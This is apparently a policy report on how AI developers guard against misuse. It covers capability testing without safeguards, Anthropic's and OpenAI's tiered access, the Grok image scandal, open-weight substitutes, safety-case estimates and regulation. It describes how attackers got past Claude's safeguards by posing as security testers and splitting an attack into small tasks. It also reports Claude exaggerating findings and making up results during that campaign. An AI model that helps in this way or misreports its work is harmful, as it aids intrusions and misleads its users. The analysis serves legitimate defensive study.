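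A developer has good reason to guard versions without refusal training even more closely than its finished models, since a thief would not have to train any refusals away.

### Why dangerous-capability tests leave the safeguards out

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. If the model refuses a task, it scores zero on it, even if it could have done the task easily. Suppose that one model can do 50% of the tasks in a test but attempts only 10% of them, while its successor can do 90% but attempts only 5%. If refusals fall evenly across the tasks, their scores are

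0.50 × 0.10 = 5%

0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

The successor looks slightly less dangerous, although its ability has nearly doubled. Anyone who got past its refusals could use all of that ability.

Filters can distort a test even more. They fired in every cybersecurity test Anthropic ran on Claude Fable 5.1, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over the work. Fable 5.1 therefore scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, and anyone testing only the public product would in effect have measured Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model of this class succeeded in 221, and Opus 5 in 131. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so these figures don't mean that 98% of attacks on real users would succeed. But they show an increase in ability that tests with the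 safeguards on would have missed.

A developer that missed such an increase would also misjudge how strong its filters need to be, how carefully to protect the model's weights, and whom to trust with a less restricted version.

Refusal training can lower a finished model's scores on biology tests even when no filter is running. For tests with human experts and several automated ones, Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training, which differs slightly from the finished model. Experts found that this version made overconfident plans and presented guesses as figures, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in it than in the finished model. If so, the tests could slightly understate what the finished model could do without its refusals.

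Tests without safeguards can't show how well the safeguards work, so a developer also needs tests with them. Anthropic gives outside testers a version of the model with its training against harmful behavior, a version without it, or both.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. At launch, Fable 5 handed flagged requests, including those about biology and chemistry, to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions without a handover.

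Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software. It also planned to give a few biology researchers a version of Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

Software on Anthropic's servers therefore separates the public model from the restricted one by controlling which filters run for each account. Anthropic can easily give each group of customers only the exemption it needs and withdraw that exemption later. But a mistake in an account's settings could do as much damage as a universal jailbreak, because someone wrongly given access to Mythos could get what Fable's filters would have blocked just by asking for it.

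Mythos has some safeguards. In its document on the September versions, Anthropic once describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" but elsewhere calls its safeguards "more permissive". The second description fits the test results better, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. The tendency to refuse is in the weights, so it remains when Anthropic switches off a filter.

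Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so the difference between their scores also shows how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer. The tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity filters interfered with them. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, some users insisted that Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the weights had not changed and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

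The handover also makes the older, weaker fallback model part of the safeguard. paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 happened while the fallback model was answering. That model is less able to give serious help with anything harmful, which limits what an attacker can gain, but it is also easier to attack, and users whose harmless requests were flagged are handed to it too. When Anthropic tested the whole system, it found that handing over made behavior slightly worse on several measures, because the fallback model is less well behaved.

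Anthropic has kept the arrangement while letting more people apply for the less restricted version. In September, it offered Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access, starting with life scientists (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Version 5.2 of both models followed on November 9. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the only difference between them is still that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations in either field can now apply through verification programs that Anthropic had recently expanded, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

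Some customers can benefit from Mythos without this vetting. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person reviews. Anthropic mainly controls the task, so a customer can have the model look for flaws but can't use it freely as a general-purpose model.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI also lets approved security workers do more, but with more levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what three of these levels allowed in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one but would not use it on a live server. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, prepared an attack on that server and tried it on a test system.

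OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive about security work than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable, so some of the difference between the two models is in their weights. GPT-5.5-Cyber's weights would therefore be more useful to a criminal who stole them than GPT-5.5's. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a thief would get the same file from either.

By late November, OpenAI had reorganized this access under the name Daybreak, with two levels called Blue and Red. OpenAI lists what each level changes:

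| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses, but not individuals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier main models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
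| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The newest models need the higher level of approval. Someone with Blue can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Sol, although OpenAI trusts that person no less than before. This makes sense if a vetting mistake does more damage when the model is more capable.

Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the work they want to do, and verify their identity. A contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and the user must then enable it for the request. Customers may use it only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell it or build it into a product for others.

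Some safeguards remain even with Red. In May, OpenAI said that ordinary trusted access still blocked help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a victim's system, spreading malware and attacking other people's systems. It also promised to monitor users of its more permissive models for misuse.

That monitoring may conflict with customers' wish for privacy. Some businesses have an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests, but OpenAI says Daybreak approval doesn't include it. A project with this arrangement must set up a separate safety process before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. Requests to that model must also come from an approved network address.

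### Judging the person instead of the request

Criminals and security testers can make identical requests, so under trusted access the provider checks the person first. If hardly anyone in the approved group is a criminal, the provider can allow the group's requests without enabling much harm, and it blocks fewer of defenders' requests by mistake.

Approving a user gives little information about any particular request. In OpenAI's example from May, the user named a live server and asked the model to attack it, but the request contained no evidence that the user had permission to do so. OpenAI writes that before it can widen access, it needs to be more certain of who each user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission to test them. Vetting is a reasonable way to establish identity, but it is much less useful for checking targets and permission, which can change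 with every job.

Someone who steals an approved account gets the access that came with it. OpenAI therefore began requiring individuals who use its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant logins, and it lets organizations confirm that they have an equivalent. Its list of approved network addresses should make a stolen password or API key even less useful. But neither measure stops malware on an approved employee's computer, since the requests would come from an approved account and network address.

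Reported unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that preceded Mythos 5, has already led to an investigation, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. This is thin evidence about how often restrictions on access fail, but the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of customers. Suppose that each approved organization has a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

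with 10 organizations: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

with 500 organizations: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The 1% figure is hypothetical, and the risks aren't really independent, because one attack on a shared supplier could affect many organizations at once. Still, a provider that opens its program to hundreds of organizations should expect some misuse and plan to detect it afterwards.

An insider can misuse an employer's access without stealing a password. An employee who tests a bank's systems for a living can use the same account to look for a way into another bank, and the requests may look like normal work. The employer can limit this by giving access only to staff who need it, which OpenAI's controls allow, and by checking their requests against the jobs it has assigned them. The employer is better placed than the AI company to make this check, because the AI company may not know what those jobs are.

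Vetting can also fail. A criminal group could apply through a front company with a convincing website, or a genuine security company could take on a client who lies about owning a system. The model might refuse a suspicious request, but this is not a dependable backup. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, accepted claims of permission it could not verify more readily than Opus 5 did, and called this result worrying.

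Stricter vetting reduces these mistakes but turns away more honest people. Independent researchers find many software flaws, but individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Moussouris similarly complained that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5. A wrongly rejected applicant has to work under the ordinary safeguards every day, so the mistake affects them for longer than a filter's false positive, which blocks one request.

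### Grok and the images of January 2026

A public product with loose rules is available without vetting. xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-known recent case, although people disagreed about whether xAI had permitted the harm or users had bypassed a safeguard.

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to have its built-in chatbot, Grok, edit pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked it to put women into bikinis or see-through clothing, and it often published the results in reply. Reuters looked at ten minutes of public requests on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21 of them.

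X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 9. Three days later, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X, citing reports of images of undressed people and sexualized images of children. On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI. The same day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers.

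The requests that caused the scandal were mostly plain ones, typed in public, and getting a picture by asking for it in ordinary words isn't hacking. Some users probably did use tricks. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes have unexpected results. His account would make at least some of these cases bypasses.

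Whether a safeguard was in place depends on the kind of picture. Grok had no effective block on bikini edits of real adults until X added one in January, so the product permitted those pictures. Charging for the feature wasn't a block, because it only changed who could use it. xAI's rules did already prohibit sexualized images of children. If Grok had a check meant to catch such images and it missed one, the user had bypassed a safeguard, even if doing so took little effort. If xAI had only a written rule, there was no safeguard to bypass, because a rule alone doesn't prevent a model from generating an image.

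After the changes on January 14, anyone who got the Grok account to undress a real person had to get past a block, as the Mindgard researchers did with their jailbreak in July, so these later cases count as bypasses. The harm to the person in the picture is the same in both months, but in July xAI could look for the jailbreak and repair the filter, whereas in early January it first had to decide that its product shouldn't make such pictures.

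The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. It asked whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the network, which a company can fail to do even if nobody jailbreaks its model.

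## What guardrails can and cannot do as a control on misuse

The case for releasing a capable model behind guardrails depends on five premises. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, and each has to be judged on different evidence.

| Short name | Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Some people who want to do harm need the model's help | What they could do without it |
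| Resistance | The guardrails stop or delay most of these people | Findings on bypass |
| No substitute | They cannot get equal help from a model without safeguards | Findings on removal, and on models that never had safeguards |
| Repair | The provider notices successful bypasses and fixes them in time | Findings on bypass, especially how long a method keeps working |
| Cost | The harmless use lost is worth less than the harm averted | Wrongly blocked requests, and estimates of harm |

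People can easily misapply evidence about one premise to another. For example, a jailbreak of Claude doesn't show whether criminals could manage without it, and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face don't show how well Claude's filters work.

The premises compare a model with guardrails to the same model without them. To justify releasing the model at all, a company must also believe that the model's benefits outweigh the harm done by people who get past the guardrails.

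### Who needs the help, and who gets past

People broke into computers and wrote phishing emails long before language models existed, so perhaps few criminals need one. Hughes and colleagues' study of cybercrime forums supports this, since the users who gained most from AI already knew how to program.

But a model can supply labor as well as knowledge. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes a hacking group that used Claude against about 30 organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Skilled hackers could presumably have attacked the same organizations without Claude, but they would have needed far more people or time.

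AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, but its testers were experts, and the best-defended systems took them hours. Most would-be misusers have less skill and can lose their accounts while they search for a jailbreak, so the premise that guardrails resist them can still hold.

A more serious problem is that the premise is about how many people guardrails stop, not how much harm they prevent. Guardrails that stop 90 amateurs but let through ten organized groups have stopped 90% of the attackers, but may prevent very little of the damage. People skilled enough to get through often need the model least, but the group in Anthropic's report had money and skill, got past the safeguards, and still gained a great deal. Skill at jailbreaking also spreads more easily than skill at hacking, because an amateur can copy a published method.

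### When another model will do

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a new model and 10% of them can bypass its guardrails. The guardrails stop the other 90 if those people have no equally useful alternative.

Now suppose that 80% of the 100 could use an equally capable model without safeguards. The guardrails make a difference only to people who can neither bypass them nor use the substitute:

100 × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.80) = 18

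The guardrails are exactly as hard to bypass as before, but they now keep the help from 18 people instead of 90.

This multiplication assumes that people who can bypass the guardrails are just as likely as others to be able to use the substitute, but the same technical skill probably helps with both. If all ten people who can bypass the guardrails could also use the substitute, 20 people would be stopped. If none of them could, 10 would be stopped. The number stopped is therefore between 10 and 20, however the two abilities are related.

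The same figures show what the company's choice of release does to the number of people who get the help:

| | No substitute | 80% can use a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Company withholds the model | 0 | 80 |
| Company releases it behind guardrails | 10 | 82 |
| Company releases it without guardrails | 100 | 100 |

A good substitute for the model weakens the case for guardrails, but also the case against releasing the model. With the substitute available, a guarded release gives help to only two people who would not otherwise have had it. If the guardrails are poor, a release can do a lot of damage, particularly when there is no substitute.

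A better filter also prevents less misuse when people have a substitute. Halving the share of people who can bypass the guardrails, from 10% to 5%, stops five more people in every 100 if there is no substitute, but only one more if there is, because the other four use it instead.

A substitute for a guarded model is often worse but still useful, whereas the discussion so far treats it as either equal or useless. Someone who can't get any exploits from the best model may be satisfied with a weaker model that writes poor ones.

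### How far open-weight models trail

A closed model's refusal prevents much misuse only if the user has no substitute for that model, and whether one exists depends on the task. Altered open-weight models will already help with a phishing message, so a closed model's refusal to write one prevents little. For the hardest hacking tasks, how much a refusal prevents depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

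CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity lag is slightly shorter than the 5 to 13 months that Positive Technologies and ITMO estimated.

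Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. One asked models to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average exploit score of the leading US models:

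| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code. Kimi K3 produced no such exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models produced one for an average of 20.

A four-month lag can coincide with such a wide gap in scores because closed models apparently improved very quickly in the first half of 2026. GLM-5.2 could match February's Opus 4.6 and still score only a third as high as the leaders in July. The guardrails protect the capability represented by that gap until an equal substitute arrives, which the lag suggests might take about four months.

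On these results, the premise held in July 2026 for the most difficult exploits but was already weaker for attacks on poorly defended networks. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if directed to and given a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and the testers had deliberately left a path through it.

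The two institutes tested the US models with their filters off, so a criminal who can't bypass those filters doesn't have a model that scores 76%. Kimi K3 may be the best tool available to that person, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly, and Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. The institutes called their assessment preliminary because they could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3.

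Someone seeking to misuse AI may do just as well with a weakly safeguarded closed model as with a downloadable one. FAR.AI estimated in July that finding a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $24. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with hacking or internet fraud. The article argues for American measures against Chinese AI developers, so it is not neutral, but this finding comes from government tests. Strong safeguards on one company's model lose much of their value when a competitor offers an equally capable model with weak ones.

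Companies differ on whether to count the other tools misusers could use when they judge their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the rules of twelve developers. Anthropic asked whether misusers could get help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compared the model only with the tools available in 2021.

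Anthropic's wording follows the substitution argument, but it allows standards to fall as other dangerous models come out, a weakness it shares with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. OpenAI's fixed date prevents this, but it also requires safeguards against help that people may already be able to get elsewhere.

### Buying time for other defenses

If open-weight models match today's closed models within months, guardrails can't keep an ability from misusers permanently. Many people who accept this still value guardrails because they give everyone else time to prepare. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, argues that advanced open-weight models shorten what it calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and the public getting it.

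The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that a new closed model can find 1,000 unknown flaws in common software, and that an open-weight model will be able to find the same flaws four months later. If defenders use the closed model to repair half of the remaining flaws each month, the number left for attackers is

1,000 × 0.5^4 ≈ 63

If they repair only 10% a month, it is

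1,000 × 0.9^4 ≈ 656

The delay is the same in both cases, but it removes most of the danger only in the first. Attackers who can bypass the closed model's guardrails don't have to wait, so they can exploit the flaws before they are repaired.

Defenders therefore need access to the abilities that the guardrails withhold from everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are attempts to provide it. On this view, Moussouris' complaint that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5 is serious, because an organization gains little from the delay if it doesn't get the stronger model before attackers do.

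The argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, although many owners install it late or never. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a delay of four or six months would help less. Leaving dangerous biology out of an open-weight model's training data could lengthen the delay, if the method works on large models.

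Delaying an attack has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because it prevents damage in the meantime. But a company that justifies its guardrails by the delay they provide should be able to name the defenses it is waiting for and say who is building them.

### Noticing a bypass in time

Anthropic's 2025 case is a good test of the repair premise because the company has described both the attack and its response. The hackers bypassed Claude's safeguards without removing them. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defenses, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually.

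Anthropic detected and responded to the campaign in ways that the developer of a downloaded model could not have. It discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it determined the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

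By then the group had broken into a handful of the roughly 30 targets. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the bypass worked. Its description of individual attacks suggests that even a quick response could be too slow. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to find a flaw and use it to break in. In another, it needed two to six hours to take and sort the contents of a database. At those speeds, an attacker could go from the first scan to stolen data in three to ten hours.

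Anthropic closed the accounts in time to limit the campaign but too late to protect the organizations the group had already entered. A ban would not remove intruders from a victim's network, and there is evidence that the hackers passed their access to other teams.

The sustained activity of the attack eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which no human user could do. A more patient group could work slowly and spread its requests over many accounts, but it would lose some of the speed that made Claude worth using. Monitoring can therefore limit the scale of an attack even when it doesn't lead to a ban.

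A company can only report the misuse it has found, so this case doesn't show that providers usually notice misuse. To estimate the share it misses, a provider could have testers stage attacks without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the team detected and how long it took. The policy that METR quotes similarly required Anthropic to show, for its most dangerous models, that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from adding meaningfully to the danger.

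Claude hindered the hackers because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. This isn't a reliable safeguard, since developers are working to eliminate the same fault for their ordinary customers.

Anthropic also argues that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators used Claude to analyze the evidence. This is a reason to think the model's benefits are large, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were adequate. The argument is most persuasive if defenders gain more from each new model than attackers do, which one investigation can't establish.

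### What the lost use has to buy

The harmless uses that guardrails block are easier to observe than the attacks they prevent, because a biologist can complain about a blocked question but nobody can point to an attack that didn't happen. Opponents of strict guardrails can therefore argue that the harm to legitimate users is certain, while the benefit is speculative.

That asymmetry in the evidence doesn't make the benefit small, and a rough calculation shows how large it would have to be. The earlier example of a very accurate filter had it block 9.5 harmful exchanges for every 500 harmless ones. If each mistake costs a user $5 worth of time, the filter is worthwhile when each harmful exchange would have done at least this much damage on average:

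(500 × $5) ÷ 9.5 ≈ $263

If 80% of the would-be misusers get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents the harm from only 1.9 of those exchanges, and the figure rises to about $1,316. A working exploit for a widely used program could easily do that much damage, but most insulting jokes could not, so the same filter can be justified for one subject and wasteful for another.

### Turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk

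Suppose that expert testers need 40 hours to bypass a model's safeguards. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist, and what they could do if they succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine these factors. Three of the researchers who wrote it work at AISI.

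A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, which is an inability case, or accept that the model is dangerous without safeguards and argue that they reduce the risk sufficiently, which is a control case. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a control case, in which a hypothetical developer wants to show that a model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

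The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour. Banning testers would slow the experiment, so the developer lets them continue but adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The resulting curve shows how long it takes to get a given number of answers despite the safeguards.

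The next step is to estimate how many attacks would succeed. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who make a serious attempt in a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries.

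Safeguards enter the calculation by making the same progress take longer. If a person can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time from the testers' curve. The chance of success that a person used to have after r/Q days now comes only after the longer period:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Say that an attack requires 200 answers and that a person can use five a day, which takes 40 days. Evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, or 100 days, for a total of 140. Of 100 people who try each year, 30 would persist for 40 days but only five for 140. Anyone who gets all 200 answers has a 20% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

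without safeguards: 30 × 0.20 = 6

with safeguards: 5 × 0.20 = 1

If 0.5 attacks a year would have succeeded without the model, releasing it behind these safeguards adds another 0.5 a year. The developer multiplies this increase by the damage per attack and compares the result with its limit.

Releasing a model to the public also means that far more people look for jailbreaks than any company could hire, and one of them may publish a method that works for everybody. In the invented example, a public universal jailbreak would remove the extra 100 days and push the number of successes back towards six a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, watch the internet for new methods, and buy jailbreaks on the black market once they are cheap enough for an amateur to afford.

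In one simulated example where the safeguards suddenly stop working, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because an amateur needs a long time to turn answers into a weapon. A developer that always repairs the safeguards or restricts the model within one month would stay below the limit. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and each developer would have to show that it could respond that fast.

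This part of the argument fails when harm comes quickly. The intrusions in Anthropic's report took hours, so a response that takes a month would come too late to stop them. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. Their calculation also covers only amateurs with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, which excludes a state-sponsored group.

The testers' hours are probably the best-measured input. The weakest inputs are the number of people who would try, their persistence, their chance of success and the damage they would do, all of which depend on expert judgment. Small changes in these guesses can matter a lot. If ten people instead of five persisted for 140 days in the invented example, there would be two successful attacks a year, and the increase caused by the release would triple from 0.5 to 1.5.

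Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the final figure as a measurement. A developer using the method has to state its guesses, which critics can then replace with their own. The developer could choose pessimistic values throughout, but might then restrict an AI model that posed little danger.

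The safety case can succeed even if the safeguards are worthless. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model already exists, so that six attacks a year would succeed whatever this developer does. The release then adds no successful attacks, and the safety case succeeds. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the developer has built good safeguards or someone else has already released an equally capable model.

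### What laws and voluntary commitments require

European, Californian and federal American rules all address safeguards, but they leave most of the difficult judgments to the developers.

The EU's voluntary code of practice offers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

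The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Developers who sign must allow a margin in case people get around their safeguards, and must keep monitoring the model after release. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They normally may not delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This limit is considerably better than the indefinite secrecy some company bounty programs impose, but it applies only to evaluators who follow the code's conditions.

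It is less clear how the code applies to open-weight models. Read strictly, it requires something that nobody yet knows how to build, since no published form of refusal training reliably survives deliberate fine-tuning. But it takes into account how a developer releases a model, and its list of possible safeguards includes filtered training data and staged access. The code also contains a version of the no-substitute premise, since it exempts developers from its rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already available for download.

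California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), its main requirements are that developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. The framework must explain how the company applies safeguards and uses outsiders to check that they work and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but the provisions that METR quotes don't set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks, so a company can comply more easily by promising less.

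The newest American commitments are in an accord, not a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor that checks them again, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

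The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
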